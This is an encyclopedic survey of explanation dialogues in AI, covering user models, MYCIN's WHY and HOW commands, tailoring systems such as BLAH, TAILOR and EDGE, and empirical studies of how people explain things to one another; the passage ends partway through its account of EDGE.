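# Explanation dialogues in AI: how a system fits an account of its behaviour to what the user knows and is asking

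## What is an explanation dialogue, and why do fixed answers fail?

An explanation dialogue is a conversation of several turns in which one party explains something and the other can question, interrupt or show confusion. In AI research, the explaining party is usually a computer system, and very often it has to explain its own behaviour, such as why it recommended a drug or chose a road. The alternative is the one-shot explanation, a single answer with no chance to ask further questions. A useful answer depends on what the listener already knows and what puzzled them, and a system can observe neither directly. This difficulty has persisted since researchers worked on machine explanation in the expert systems of the 1970s.

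A route planner sends two drivers over the hill road, and both ask why. The first expected to cross the bridge and does not know it is closed. The second knows about the closure but thinks the motorway is faster than the hills. "The bridge is closed" answers the first driver's question, but it gives the second no new information, and that driver may reasonably suspect that the planner has overlooked the motorway. The planner could list all its reasons, but then each driver would have to search the list for the relevant one.

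To tell the two apart, the planner needs a user model, a record of what the system takes a user to know, believe and want. One common kind, the overlay model, treats the user's knowledge as a subset of the system's own, so the planner marks which of its facts the driver also knows. This works for the first driver, who just doesn't know that the bridge is closed. It works badly for the second, who believes the motorway is faster. If the planner's data show that the motorway is slower today, this belief is a misconception, a belief that conflicts with what the system takes to be true. An overlay can't represent it, because it records only which of the system's facts the user has or lacks.

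A simpler device is the stereotype, a set of default assumptions about a class of users that holds until evidence overrides it. The planner might assume that anyone who lives in the valley has heard about the bridge. Common ground is stricter than knowledge because it covers only what both parties take themselves to share. The second driver knows about the bridge, but until the driver or the planner mentions it, neither can rely on the other knowing. The question "why P rather than Q?" contrasts a fact, P, with a foil, Q, which is the alternative the questioner has in mind. Both drivers ask about the same fact, the hill road, but without saying so, one has the bridge as the foil and the other has the motorway.

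Kass and Finin (1988) argue in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations* that any system that produces an explanation makes assumptions about what its user knows. They say that a system whose users vary in their knowledge needs an explicit model of each one to explain well.

### Explaining as a kind of conversation

"The bridge is closed" is true in both cars, but saying it in the second is a conversational fault of a kind the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975. Grice proposed that people who talk cooperatively follow four maxims: they are truthful (quality), clear (manner), informative (quantity) and relevant (relation). Being informative generally means not telling people what they already know.

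The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that these maxims apply to explanations as they do to any other remark. He repeated the argument in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (Hilton, 1991), using the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example. Suppose someone who knows nothing about rockets asks why the shuttle exploded and is told that it took off in cold weather. The listener cannot see why this is relevant without knowing that rubber rings sealed the booster rockets and that cold makes rubber stiff. Someone who has followed the inquiry already knows about the cold and would learn more from hearing how the seals performed in it. The word "O-rings", the name for these seals, is clear to one listener and jargon to another. A system can check the truth of an answer against its own records, but to follow the other three maxims it has to know something about the listener.

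Hilton and colleagues split explaining into two stages. In the first, hypothesis generation, the explainer works out what caused the event. In the second, explanation tuning, the explainer uses that diagnosis to answer someone's particular question. Hilton argues that every why-question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another, so the tuned explanation has to address that contrast.

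Hilton found some experimental evidence that people judge whether an explanation is true separately from whether it is relevant. In one story, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks, so the hammer blow looks like the explanation. When subjects learned that this was a routine factory test, they found "the hammer hit it" less informative, less relevant and less good as an explanation, but no less true. Every watch in the factory gets hit, so the blow no longer distinguishes this one, and a fault in the glass becomes the better answer. In a second story, a factory worker with lung cancer blames the factory, but he also smokes heavily and the disease runs in his family. Here the extra facts made subjects doubt that the explanation was true. In both cases subjects rated explanations that the experimenter supplied, so the results are much better evidence of what makes an answer good than of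 whether people manage to produce one in conversation.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN, the program that set the pattern for machine explanation, did the first of Hilton's two jobs and hardly attempted the second. A group at Stanford University developed it during the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. It was an expert system, a program that reasons with if-then rules obtained from specialists, and it worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules whose conclusions concerned its identity. The conditions of those rules became new goals, and MYCIN repeated the process until it reached something it had to ask the physician. Each question was therefore a way to test a particular rule, which MYCIN was using to pursue a particular goal.

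The explanation facility grew out of a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, recounts that Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group realised that showing the rule in English would give a physician at least a partial reason for the question on the screen. Randall Davis then changed the command to WHY, added a record of the chain of goals and rules, and wrote a companion command, HOW.

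Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. Because a bare "why" could mean several things, MYCIN first states its interpretation of the question, then answers that the information will help determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection also came from outside the hospital, rule 37 gives strong evidence (0.8, where 1 is complete certainty) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and explains that rule 3 uses the category to determine the organism's identity.

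HOW instead traces a finding back to its source. For the finding about oxygen, the system shows rule 27, which gave 0.8 for that finding and 0.2 for a rival one. For the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician had answered.

This was already a dialogue of a sort, since the physician could go up or down the chain as far as it reached. The answers were accurate because the text came straight from the rules in use. After a consultation, the physician could also name a foil. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN found the one rule that could have concluded streptococcus and, on request, explained that the rule needed a round organism and this one was a rod. But the physician had to supply the alternative. If a physician asked why MYCIN did not think the organism was *E. coli* when it had concluded that it was, the program explained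 how it had reached that conclusion. The wording of the question was good evidence that the physician had misunderstood, but MYCIN had no user model in which to record this.

A trace like this suits a reader who already knows the rules and needs only a reminder. After building a tutoring program, GUIDON, on top of MYCIN, William Clancey was surprised by how little the explanation facility could do for a student, as he reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One of his examples, which Southwick (1991) repeats in *Explaining reasoning*, is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under seven. MYCIN could print the rule but couldn't explain that the drug discolours young children's teeth, because nobody had put that reason in. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, give a similar case in which MYCIN recommended a pair of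 drugs for a serious infection without mentioning that each strengthens the other's effect. A specialist supplies the missing step without noticing, but a student may reread the rule several times and still not understand it.

The level of detail was another problem. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, complains that a user who wanted a broad overview would get a detailed account of individual steps. MYCIN let physicians add a number to WHY to cover several rules at once, but according to Wallis and Shortliffe, people seldom used this option. Gilbert also observes that a trace concerns only one case. To generalize from it, the reader must work out which particulars mattered, which again requires a good knowledge of the rules.

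During a consultation, MYCIN gave the word "why" one meaning, roughly "what use is this piece of information?". A physician who meant "why ask me this when the laboratory report settles it?" would have got the same reply. MYCIN also treated each question almost as if it were the first. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes how the project's members reviewed MYCIN's poor answers and found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what information about the patient was available, and what had come up earlier.

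### Three attempts to fit the answer to the asker

Weiner's system BLAH, from 1980, started from the same kind of trace. In Gilbert's account, BLAH divided its knowledge base into a "user's view" and a system's view. The user's view held the statements and deductions that the user presumably knew already, so BLAH deleted them from the explanation. It then applied rules that broke a complicated explanation into smaller ones joined by linking phrases, and passed the result to a program that wrote the English sentences. Weiner had derived these rules from studies of how people explain decisions and plans to one another. Wallis and Shortliffe mention that BLAH followed these people in giving the differences between alternatives before the similarities. A user could also ask why the system preferred one recommendation to another.

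This pruning turns Grice's maxim of quantity into a procedure, and it would spare the second driver an unnecessary explanation about the bridge. The risk is that the planner wrongly records that the first driver knows about the closure and deletes the only sentence that driver needed. The remaining explanation may still read perfectly well.

In work first published in 1982, Wallis and Shortliffe replaced the yes-or-no division with numbers. Their prototype stored medical knowledge as chains of causes. Whoever entered a concept scored its complexity and importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program mentioned a concept if its complexity lay between the user's expertise and two points above it. It also mentioned the two ends of the chain and any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise. When it left out a concept, it linked the neighbouring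 ones directly.

In their worked example, the program explains how hyperparathyroidism, an overactivity of the glands that regulate calcium, causes kidney stones. The table shows the stored chain from cause to effect and which concepts the program mentions to users at each of two levels.

| Concept in the chain | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | mentioned | mentioned |
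| Raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | – | – |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | – | mentioned |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | – | mentioned |
| Hypercalcemia (high blood calcium) | 3 | 8 | mentioned | mentioned |
| Increased calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | – | mentioned |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | mentioned | mentioned |

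The program told the less expert user that hyperparathyroidism causes high blood calcium, which causes stones. It gave the more expert user the mechanism. Hypercalcemia was too simple a concept for a user at level 6, and the program kept it only because it was important. Links between concepts also had complexity scores. When the link between two easy concepts was too hard for the user, the program added a short written justification, which partly fixed the fault Clancey had found in MYCIN.

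A user who wanted more detail could ask for it, which raised the upper limit by another two points but left the lower limit unchanged. Someone who overrates themselves at level 6, fails to follow the answer and asks for more detail will therefore be told about cyclic AMP as well. The explanation gets easier only if the user thinks to type in a lower number. A single number is also a crude description of a person, and Wallis and Shortliffe suggested separate ratings for different parts of the subject. They also wrote that a program must correct its model of the user. If a user asks about something the program had assumed they knew, it should revise the model before it answers. They left both dialogue and model correction out of the prototype.

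Both systems varied how much the user heard, but Paris argued in *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise* (1988) that experts and novices need different kinds of information. She compared descriptions of devices in adult encyclopedias and a Chevrolet manual for mechanics with descriptions in junior encyclopedias, school textbooks and a car manual for beginners. The texts for adults and mechanics mostly described an object's parts and their properties, while the texts for children and beginners described the process by which the object works. Collier's encyclopedia of 1962, for instance, divides a telephone handset into transmitter and receiver and then describes the components of each. Britannica Junior of 1963 explains how sound from the speaker's mouth reaches a vibrating disk, which squeezes carbon granules together, and how the sound then travels along the wire as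 a varying current.

Paris drew on Grice to explain why descriptions for experts and novices differ. An expert can work out how an object functions from its parts, and so does not need a description of the process. A novice given only a list of parts would not understand how they work together.

Her program TAILOR produced both kinds of description and could mix them. Its user model, which was close to a plain overlay, listed which objects in the knowledge base and which basic concepts, such as electricity, the user understood. TAILOR described an object's parts if the user knew the object, its more general class, or at least half of the parts that mattered to how it worked. Otherwise it traced the process. It made this choice again for each part. For a user who understood loudspeakers but not microphones, TAILOR began with the parts of a telephone, since the receiver is a kind of loudspeaker.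 When it reached the transmitter, it switched to the process and explained how a voice makes the current vary, then went back to listing parts. Switching in this way allowed eight different descriptions of one type of telephone, compared with two for a pair of stereotypes.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. Paris inferred the two strategies from texts and their intended readers, and did not report testing whether novices understand a process description better. She wrote that establishing exactly when to switch would take a thorough psychological study. Readers of an adult encyclopedia are also not necessarily experts. Still, the observation that a novice may need a different explanation, and not just a shorter one, is an advance on scores for complexity.

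TAILOR, like the other two systems, had no way to detect from the conversation that its model of the user was wrong. It received the model as input and updated it after each description from the objects it had just described, so a user who got lost halfway through the description of a transmitter would presumably be recorded as understanding transmitters. Paris pointed out that a user who asks the same question twice has probably not understood the answer, but she left using that clue to later work. Wallis and Shortliffe relied on the user's own estimate, and Gilbert's account of BLAH includes no step at which a user's reply changes the user's view.

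Even with a better first guess, a system would still need such a check. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, point out that in recorded conversations between people, those seeking advice often misunderstand the first explanation and ask follow-up questions. They conclude that a system must be able to answer such questions or explain again in another way. Gilbert had argued that an ordinary session with a computer gives the system too little evidence to sort users into more than a few crude stereotypes, and proposed that user and system negotiate an explanation through dialogue. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, at the end of the 1980s, was an early attempt at an explanation that changes as the listener responds. The second driver could correct the planner just by saying "I know about the bridge", but BLAH, TAILOR and the kidney-stone program had no way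 to use such a reply.

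## How do people explain things to each other in recorded conversations?

In conversation, a listener can redirect an explanation with far less than a statement of what they already know. Moore and Paris (1992), in *Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models*, examine a conversation that Moore recorded between a teacher and a student. The student has to program a calculator that handles ordinary expressions such as 2 + 3 × 4. The program keeps the numbers and the operators on two stacks, which are lists where the last item added is the first to come off. Each operator has a precedence, a rank that decides which operation goes first, and plus and minus both have rank 1.

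The student asks what type of data the operator stack should hold. The teacher says characters would be the natural choice, but whole numbers would also work, with 1 standing for plus, 2 for minus, and so on up to 5. The student confuses these codes with the precedences and asks whether plus and minus are both 1. The teacher explains that the precedence goes into a separate variable and goes over plus and minus again. The student replies "Oh... uh... uh...", and this hesitation alone prompts the teacher to offer another method, a routine that works out the precedence whenever the program meets an operator.

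The teacher can't tell from the mumble what the problem is, and the teacher's guess seems to have been only partly right. The student next says that characters can't go on a stack of whole numbers, which returns to the original question about data types. Later the student asks whether to store the operator or its precedence, hears "the operator", and asks "Only?" The teacher then explains that you can work out the precedence from the operator, but not the reverse. Moore and Paris point out that a teacher with a complete model of the student would have said this the first time. The teacher and student manage anyway, because the student keeps reacting and the teacher keeps trying. When Alison Cawsey designed EDGE, she also started from transcripts, in her case of people explaining electronic circuits.

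Moore and Paris also summarise studies by Falzon (1987) and Cahour (1990, 1991) of how experts judge what kind of person they are advising. The experts quickly assign the person a stereotype, which shapes their first answers, and refine it as the conversation goes on. If the person's replies show that the stereotype doesn't fit, they change it and answer differently. This lets an adviser start with very little information, but it depends on the replies showing when the stereotype is wrong.

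### Explanations that nobody asked for

Moore's student asks one question after another, whereas colleagues at work seem to do much more of their explaining unprompted. Karsenty and Brezillon (1995), in *Cooperative problem solving and explanation*, analysed two kinds of working conversation. In four meetings, a designer presented a planned database for a stock of garments to the people who would use it. In the aerospace industry, two pairs, each an engineer and a draughtsman, designed mechanical parts over two and four weeks respectively. Karsenty and Brezillon separated what people said to get the task done from what they said to help the other person understand or accept it, and counted the second kind as explanation. Explanation made up 31.5% of the words in the engineering conversations.

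In the database meetings, the designer gave an average of 25 unprompted explanations per meeting and only three in answer to a question. Just 64 of his 222 proposals came with an unprompted explanation. In some of these, he told the users what a new item was for, such as an order number that would let them retrieve every article in an order. In others, he addressed a conflict between his proposal and what the users expected. He had earlier left out garment sizes because the machine would work them out, so when he put them back he described the few cases that needed manual entry. He also supported claims that the users might doubt, such as that garment prices changed constantly.

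Karsenty and Brezillon conclude that the designer was predicting which proposals the users could not accept from what they already knew. If so, when he explains nothing, the users can infer that he expects them to work out the rest for themselves. If they then ask a question, his prediction was wrong, and he should correct his picture of them as well as answer. Wallis and Shortliffe had proposed much the same rule for their medical program. MYCIN had no equivalent of the designer's unprompted explanations.

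The designer never explained his technical reasoning, such as why he had made an employee's address an attribute rather than a separate entity. The users wanted to know what each item was for and how they would use it, whereas another database designer might well have asked about the structure. This is a problem for systems that answer "why" by printing their reasoning, though the evidence comes from a single designer. Karsenty and Brezillon also inferred the users' needs largely from what he chose to explain, so their list could be missing any need he overlooked.

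The people asking questions also contributed to the explanations. One included a possible answer in the question, asking whether a part was in two pieces because of problems with assembly. Another said that extra paper forms always get lost before asking for a more realistic solution. The second driver could do the same by asking, "Why the hills, when the motorway is faster?"

Similar remarks help with repair, the turns in which people signal and fix a failure of understanding. In a telephone call that Karsenty and Brezillon quote, a former student asks a professor for a letter of recommendation. The professor is confused, asks whether they are talking about the same thing, and mentions having heard that the student wanted a position in the professor's laboratory. The student can then see the cause of the confusion and explain that this laboratory isn't on the list.

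The engineers and the draughtsmen explained things to each other. In one exchange, a draughtsman explained why a solution would cause trouble, the engineer explained that a different part was in the way, and they changed the solution. Karsenty and Brezillon therefore reject the assumption that the system always has the right interpretation and the user only has to reach it. The second driver may be right about the motorway, in which case the planner needs correcting.

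### From transcripts to a protocol

Madumal, Miller and colleagues at the University of Melbourne looked for a general pattern in such conversations that a machine could follow. They published a first version in *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and a formal version and a test of it in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They analysed 398 dialogues of six types using grounded theory, in which researchers label small pieces of text by hand, group the labels, and derive a model from the groups.

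| Participants | Source | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| One questioner, different explainers | Journalists' interviews | 88 |
| One explainer, different questioners | Interviews with the Australian prime minister Malcolm Turnbull | 30 |
| People questioning chatbots | Judges' transcripts from the 2016 Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | 68 |
| A chatbot questioning people | Conversations with ELIZA, an early chatbot | 17 |
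| Many questioners, many explainers | "Ask me anything" sessions on Reddit | 50 |
| Several questioners, one explainer | Hearings of the United States Supreme Court | 145 |

In the resulting protocol, a dialogue usually opens with a question. The explainer either answers it or asks for clarification. After an answer, the questioner can acknowledge it, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. A follow-up leads to further explanation, and this can repeat as often as the two like while they stay on the original question. A new topic starts a new dialogue. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, in which the other party may concede or object. Afterwards, the two can return to the explanation or stop.

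Madumal and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Douglas Walton's dialogue model, which has an opening, an argumentation stage and a closing stage. Walton's closing stage is a separate examination dialogue that tests whether the explanation succeeded. Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their transcripts, where the closest thing was the questioner acknowledging the answer. Their protocol also includes loops and embedded arguments, which they say Walton's model lacks.

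The examination, in which the listener shows that they understood the explanation, may be missing largely because of the conversations chosen. A judge has little reason to prove to a lawyer that the answer was clear, and Madumal and colleagues expect that teaching sessions would give a different result. They name the protocol's inability to evaluate an explanation as a key limitation.

Madumal and colleagues also found that questioners tended to give some background when asking a person, as Karsenty and Brezillon's colleagues did, but almost never when asking a chatbot. They also rarely argued with chatbots. The researchers suggest that people did not expect a chatbot to understand the background. These chatbots were old and weak, so users may well give today's language models more background.

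To test the protocol, Madumal and colleagues had 14 people play a computer version of *Ticket to Ride*, a railway-building game. A software agent predicted the opponent's plans from the opponent's moves and gaze, and a hidden person turned the predictions into chat messages. In one dialogue, the agent said the opponent was planning a route through Pittsburgh, the player objected that it was El Paso, and the agent agreed and gave a new prediction. The protocol fitted 96 of the 101 dialogues. The other five didn't fit because dialogue moves overlapped, for example when a player asked a follow-up question and then started an argument without waiting for the answer.

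This result is weaker than it looks because the hidden person was following the protocol, so one side of every conversation conformed to it by design. The study also did not measure whether the players understood the predictions any better.

### What people ask a machine

The protocol sets out when someone may ask a question, but not what they are likely to ask. In *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, Kuźba and Biecek (2020) collected questions using dr_ant, a chatbot that discussed a model predicting whether a passenger would have survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Users could enter their own age, sex and class of travel, or take the role of a ready-made passenger. Over two weeks, the researchers gathered 621 usable conversations containing 5,675 user messages.

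General "why" questions came up at least once in 73 conversations, and "what if" questions, such as "what if I'm older?", in 72. Users asked what the chatbot knew about them in 57 conversations, although a button had suggested this question. They asked about the data, such as how many women survived, in 54, and about how to improve one's chances in 24. Only one conversation included a question about why the predictions for two passengers differed.

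That single case need not count against Hilton's claim that every why-question contains a contrast, because Kuźba and Biecek's contrastive category covers only explicit comparisons between two passengers. They filed "why is my chance so low?" under "why", and it surely implies a contrast with some higher chance, perhaps another passenger's or the one the user had expected. A "what if" question names an alternative. Some users also entered a second passenger's details and compared the two predictions themselves. So the foil usually goes unstated, and the system has to infer it.

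The proportions may not hold for other users. Most of the users studied came from the data science community, which may explain why so many asked about the data, and some may have seen a demonstration of what the chatbot could do.

### One topic, five listeners

*Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (Wachsmuth and Alshomary, 2022) studies conversations in which the explainer's only job is to be understood. They come from *5 Levels*, a *Wired* video series in which an expert explains one topic per episode, such as blockchain or black holes, to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a colleague. The corpus has 65 dialogues on 13 topics. Five freelancers labelled all 1,550 turns, with only moderate agreement (between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

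Conversations with a child stayed closer to the main topic, with 8.4% of turns on a related subject, compared with 30.9% in conversations with a colleague. Statements that gave information rose from 34.0% of turns with children to 52.9% with colleagues, while feedback on what the other person had said fell from 25.6% to 9.5%. Check questions also became less common as the listener's expertise increased. The labels don't separate causal explanations from analogies or other types, so the corpus can't show whether Paris was right that novices need to be told how a thing works and experts what its parts are.

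Some of this pattern may be specific to experts on camera. *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (2024) compares the *Wired* videos with a corpus of everyday explanations, each of which begins with a request for an explanation. In the everyday corpus, 50.5% of turns were about the main topic, compared with 27.7% in the *Wired* videos.

The experts in the videos used 14.1% of their turns to test what the listener already knew and another 7.1% to test whether the listener had understood. Something like Walton's examination therefore does occur when the explainer is teaching. The listeners also talked a good deal, and 35.5% of their turns were explanations.

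Listeners signalled that they had not understood in only 16 of their 760 turns, and that they had understood in 104. The true number of difficulties was probably higher, because each turn got only one label, a confused listener may ask a question instead, and *Wired* seems to have trimmed the videos. Even so, a system that relies on people to say when they don't understand would have had few chances to correct itself in five hours of conversation.

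### How well explainers judge their listeners

The experts in the videos knew roughly who was coming, so they could fit their explanations to a stereotype from the start. Experiments confirm that people fit an explanation to the listener when they know what the listener knows. *Attribution in Conversational Context* (Slugoski et al., 1993) starts from the fact that an event usually has several necessary conditions, any of which a speaker could name as the cause. Its first experiment supported the idea that speakers pick the condition the enquirer doesn't know about. In the second, speakers explained the same event to enquirers who they believed knew different things about it, and they changed the explanation accordingly. High self-monitors, people who watch closely how they come across, did this no more than others and if anything less.

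People also respond to hints about what interests the listener. In *Telling what they want to know*, college students explained cases of mass murder on a questionnaire that identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist. The students gave causes that fit the researcher's presumed interests.

In both studies, the speakers had some idea about the listener before they began. A tutor has to get that information from the conversation, and tutors are poor at it. Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, had 11 undergraduates in biology or nursing teach 22 eighth-grade pupils about blood circulation. Each tutor taught one pupil freely, but with a second pupil could only give prompts to explain, without adding information. Twice in each session, the pupil drew the path of blood through the body, and the tutor drew the path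 they thought the pupil had in mind. Equipment failures left 15 tutor-pupil pairs to analyse.

The tutors identified 63% of the correct facts that a pupil lacked, but only 7% of the false beliefs that pupils showed. They recognised a pupil's overall picture of the circulation 82% of the time when it was the most accurate one, but only 15% of the time when it was any other. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the tutors mostly assumed that pupils knew what they had been told. TAILOR was built on the same assumption about its users. In effect, the tutors also kept an overlay model, which has no place for misconceptions.

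The tutors in that study were novices, and the sample was small. *Does Teaching Experience Help?* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2011) repeated the drawing task with 46 pairs. The tutors were 25 biology students and 21 biology teachers with an average of 13 years' experience. The researchers scored each drawing from 0 to 11, where 10 or more meant a correct picture. Halfway through, the pupils averaged 6.52 and their tutors' estimates averaged 8.09. By the end, the pupils averaged 7.93 and the estimates 10.07, so on average the tutors now credited their pupils with a correct picture.

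The teachers' estimates were not significantly more accurate than the student tutors'. The student tutors' overestimates grew from 1.04 points to 2.28 during the session, while the teachers' stayed at around 2. Both groups nevertheless felt they were judging better by the end. Teachers who rated their own judgement higher were more accurate, but student tutors who did so were not.

Herppich and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which Chi, Siler and Jeong also found that student tutors overestimated how much pupils had right and underestimated how much they had wrong. Chi and colleagues attributed this to tutors using their own correct understanding as the standard. Herppich and colleagues connect it with Nickerson's theory that people first assume another person knows what they themselves know, then adjust for the group that person belongs to, and finally for what that person says and does.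 The tutors apparently did not adjust enough. Falzon and Cahour's experts did change their minds, but only when a reply exposed the mistake, and a pupil who is confidently wrong may never give such a reply.

This makes transcripts risky for a system to imitate. Neither the Melbourne corpus nor the *Wired* corpus records whether the listener ended up understanding, so a system that learns the most common moves may also learn the tutors' overconfidence. *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* gives dialogues quality scores from 1 to 5 and relates them to the moves people made, but these scores don't test what the listener learned.

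Asking listeners to explain things back looks more worth copying. In Jeong and colleagues' study, tutors noticed none of the students' false beliefs and 54% of the gaps in their knowledge when they taught freely. When they could only prompt, they noticed 13% of the false beliefs and 70% of the gaps. The prompting session always came second, so practice may account for some of the improvement, and 13% is still very low. A system could at least compare a user's own account with its records. This would be a form of Walton's examination, which was absent from the Melbourne transcripts.

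Accurate judgement of what a learner knows may also matter less than it seems. Herppich and colleagues' pupils improved in the second half of the session even though their tutors overrated them. But the pupils were also reading a textbook passage, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the tutoring contributed. Other experiments have tested what happens when advisers are given information about a layperson's knowledge instead of having to guess it. A system that communicates by text has a further disadvantage, because a user who would have said "Oh... uh..." to a teacher may type nothing.

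## How did Cawsey's EDGE system conduct an explanation?

EDGE, the Explanatory Discourse Generator, explained how simple electronic circuits behave and let the user interrupt. Alison Cawsey built it at the University of Edinburgh for her doctoral thesis and later described it in a book, *Explanation and Interaction* (1992). BLAH, TAILOR and the kidney-stone program each worked out an explanation and delivered it whole. In *Generating Explanatory Discourse* (1989), Cawsey wanted a system that could also handle interruptions, check what a novice had understood, respond to apparent misconceptions and update its assumptions about the novice. She wrote that no earlier system had combined all of these, although each depends on the others. For instance, a system may need to pause to find out what the user knows, and the answer may change what it should explain next.

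Many of the published examples concern a light detector, a circuit in which two resistors split a supply voltage between them. One resistor is fixed, and the other is light-dependent, so its resistance falls as the light gets brighter. This changes how the voltage is split, so the circuit's output voltage varies with the light. Engineers call a circuit that splits a voltage this way a potential divider.

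### Separate rules for content and conversation

Before designing the system, Cawsey collected transcripts of people explaining circuits, some in conversation with a listener and some without any interaction. Carberry, in a 1994 review of *Explanation and Interaction*, reports that the two kinds were markedly similar in content. Cawsey could therefore build on existing methods for planning the content of a text and treat the conversation as a separate problem. The similarity in content doesn't show whether listeners learned as much from one kind as from the other.

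To structure the conversation, Cawsey started from a model of classroom talk that the linguists John Sinclair and Malcolm Coulthard published in 1975. The model has four levels: transactions consist of exchanges, exchanges of moves, and moves of acts. A typical exchange has three moves: the teacher asks a question, a pupil answers, and the teacher comments on the answer. The model fitted much of what Cawsey found, but she had to extend it to cover some exchanges, such as those in which the explainer checks whether the listener knows a concept before deciding how to explain something. Unlike a teacher asking a test question, the explainer doesn't already know the answer and needs it to continue.

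EDGE has one set of rules for content and another for dialogue. Gilbert reprints an early version of the content rules, which Cawsey derived from instructors' explanations. Each rule breaks a task into smaller ones.

| Task | How to carry it out |
|---|---|
| Explain a circuit | Describe it, explain its behaviour and summarize; or give its type and summarize |
| Describe it | Give its type and function and describe its components; or use an analogy |
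| Describe a component | Give its function and how its output responds to its input |
| Give the type | Name the kind of circuit and the kind of function it has |
| Give the function | State which outputs depend on which inputs |
| Explain the behaviour | Explain the dependencies, then what each input does to the output |
| Summarize | Give the function and the input-output behaviour |

The first two rows allow three overall explanations, each ending with a summary. A listener may get a full description and then the behaviour, an analogy and then the behaviour, or just the circuit's type. The third is presumably for someone who already knows that type of circuit.

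EDGE chooses among the rules using two kinds of condition, constraints and prerequisites. Constraints determine whether it can use a rule. Gilbert gives the example of an analogy, which only makes sense if the listener understands the component used for comparison. Without evidence that the listener does, a system has to describe the original component some other way. Prerequisites are background knowledge that the listener needs first. If the listener doesn't know what a resistor is, EDGE can explain resistors and then carry on; otherwise, it leaves that part out. BLAH also left out what the user presumably knew, but EDGE can put the missing part back when the assumption turns out to be wrong.

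*Supporting Constructive Learning with a Feedback Planner* (Core, Moore and Zinn, 2000) gives an example of a content rule in the later system: to describe a device, explain its function, structure and behaviour. The rule doesn't mention light or voltage. A separate knowledge base supplies the facts about each circuit, so Cawsey did not have to write new rules for each circuit.

The dialogue rules follow Sinclair and Coulthard's levels. At the start of a transaction, the rules add a comment about the explanation itself, such as announcing that EDGE will now explain how the circuit works. At the level of moves, they add markers such as "right" and "OK". They also control how EDGE asks questions and deals with interruptions. The systematic review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) groups this work with other proposals that divide an explanatory dialogue into an opening, an explanation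 and a closing stage.

This separation remained unusual for years. Zinn, Moore and Core (2005), in *Intelligent Information Presentation for Tutoring Systems*, compared EDGE with several later tutoring systems and found that only EDGE kept planning the lesson separate from managing the conversation. In APE, the planner behind a tutor on blood circulation, a single rule could contain both "No, actually" and the hint that followed it. Making that tutor reject answers more gently would have required editing its teaching rules.

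### Planning one turn at a time

EDGE plans its explanation one turn at a time. It keeps an agenda of goals it still has to achieve. Cooper notes in *Book reviews* (1994) that these goals are only partly in order. Before each turn, EDGE takes an unfinished goal and applies rules to break it into smaller goals until it reaches a step it can carry out immediately, such as stating a fact or asking a question. It then fills in a template, a ready-made sentence with gaps for names and values, and leaves the other goals for later. When the user responds, EDGE updates its user model and plans the next turn.

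Core and colleagues explain that EDGE delays planning as much as possible so that it can use the most current information about the student. If EDGE planned its explanation of how the light-dependent resistor behaves at the start, for example, it would have to rely on its first guess about the user. Because it waits, a question from the user in the fifth turn can still add a definition to the explanation or make one unnecessary.

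According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), each choice depends on how far the dialogue has progressed through its goals and subgoals, which part of the device is under discussion, and what the system assumes the user knows.

Core and colleagues compare this to how engineers control robots. At the lowest level, a robot has physical skills such as grasping a handle. A middle level runs sequences of these skills and monitors whether they succeed, and a top level decides which sequences to run. If the hand misses the handle, the robot needs a new plan, much as a tutor does when a pupil gives an unexpected answer. Before each turn, EDGE's top level adds a little to the current sequence, and its templates correspond to the robot's skills.

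In 1989, Gilbert doubted that whole dialogues should be planned, though he accepted that a prepared structure helps within a single turn. Neither party can predict what the other will say or when, so he thought a planned dialogue would seem stilted and force the human to adapt to the system. The alternative was what conversation analysts call local management, where each turn depends on its immediate context and nobody monitors the overall shape of the dialogue.

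EDGE is a compromise between the two. It has an overall goal, which a tutor needs to cover the whole circuit, but it settles the details turn by turn. The user can ask a question only when EDGE pauses, whereas under the turn-taking rules that Gilbert describes, a listener has a chance to speak after roughly every clause.

### What EDGE assumes about the user

Users start by stating their level of expertise, much as they did in Wallis and Shortliffe's program. EDGE then uses a stereotype for that level to fill in an overlay model, which has an entry for each concept. According to Carberry, the overlay distinguishes concepts that are familiar to the user from those that might be. TAILOR only listed what the user understood. If EDGE can't tell from the model whether the user knows a concept, and the choice of explanation depends on this, it can ask the user.

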